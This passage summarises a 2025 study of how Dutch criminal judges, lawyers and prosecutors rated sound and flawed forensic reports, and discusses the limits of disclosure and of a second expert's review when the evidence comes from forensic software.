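Disclosure helps only if a recipient can recognise a fault. In the best test of this, *The impact of institutional authority on forensic evidence evaluation*, de Roo, Stevens and de Poot (2025) recruited 71 Dutch criminal judges, 48 lawyers and 14 prosecutors. Each participant read two short reports, one on bloodstains and one on pathology. One of the two was sound, while the other contained three unsupported claims and two instances of the prosecutor's fallacy.

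On a five-point scale, participants gave the sound reports an average reliability of 3.3 and the unsound ones 3.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. They rated 44% of the unsound reports as reliable or very reliable. Of the 78 people who rated their two reports differently, 46 preferred the sound one and 32 the unsound one. Only seven participants mentioned the prosecutor's fallacy.

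Participants criticised the reasoning in 32% of the unsound reports and 15% of the sound ones, so some noticed that something was wrong even if they could not name it. But they disagreed about what a correct statement meant. Every report described evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100, which some considered strong and others weak. Taking courses in Bayesian statistics was not significantly related to how participants rated the reports, and those with more years in criminal law tended to rate both sound and unsound reports as more reliable.

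Among the 97 participants who remembered which institution had supposedly written their reports, unsound reports also seemed more reliable with the logo of the Netherlands Forensic Institute than with that of an invented laboratory. A well-known program's reputation might have the same effect, though the study did not test software.

Participants worked online for 15 to 20 minutes without a full case file or an opposing expert, and many people who opened the questionnaire did not finish it. Judges may do better in a real trial, particularly when another expert points out the mistake. De Roo and colleagues suggest a second expert's evaluation when the first expert is not on an official register or when the court doubts its ability to assess the report. A lawyer who overlooks a fallacy in a two-page report is also unlikely to find a faulty function in 170,000 lines of code. To evaluate software,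 the second expert would need the input files, the settings and enough paid time to test them, as well as the report.
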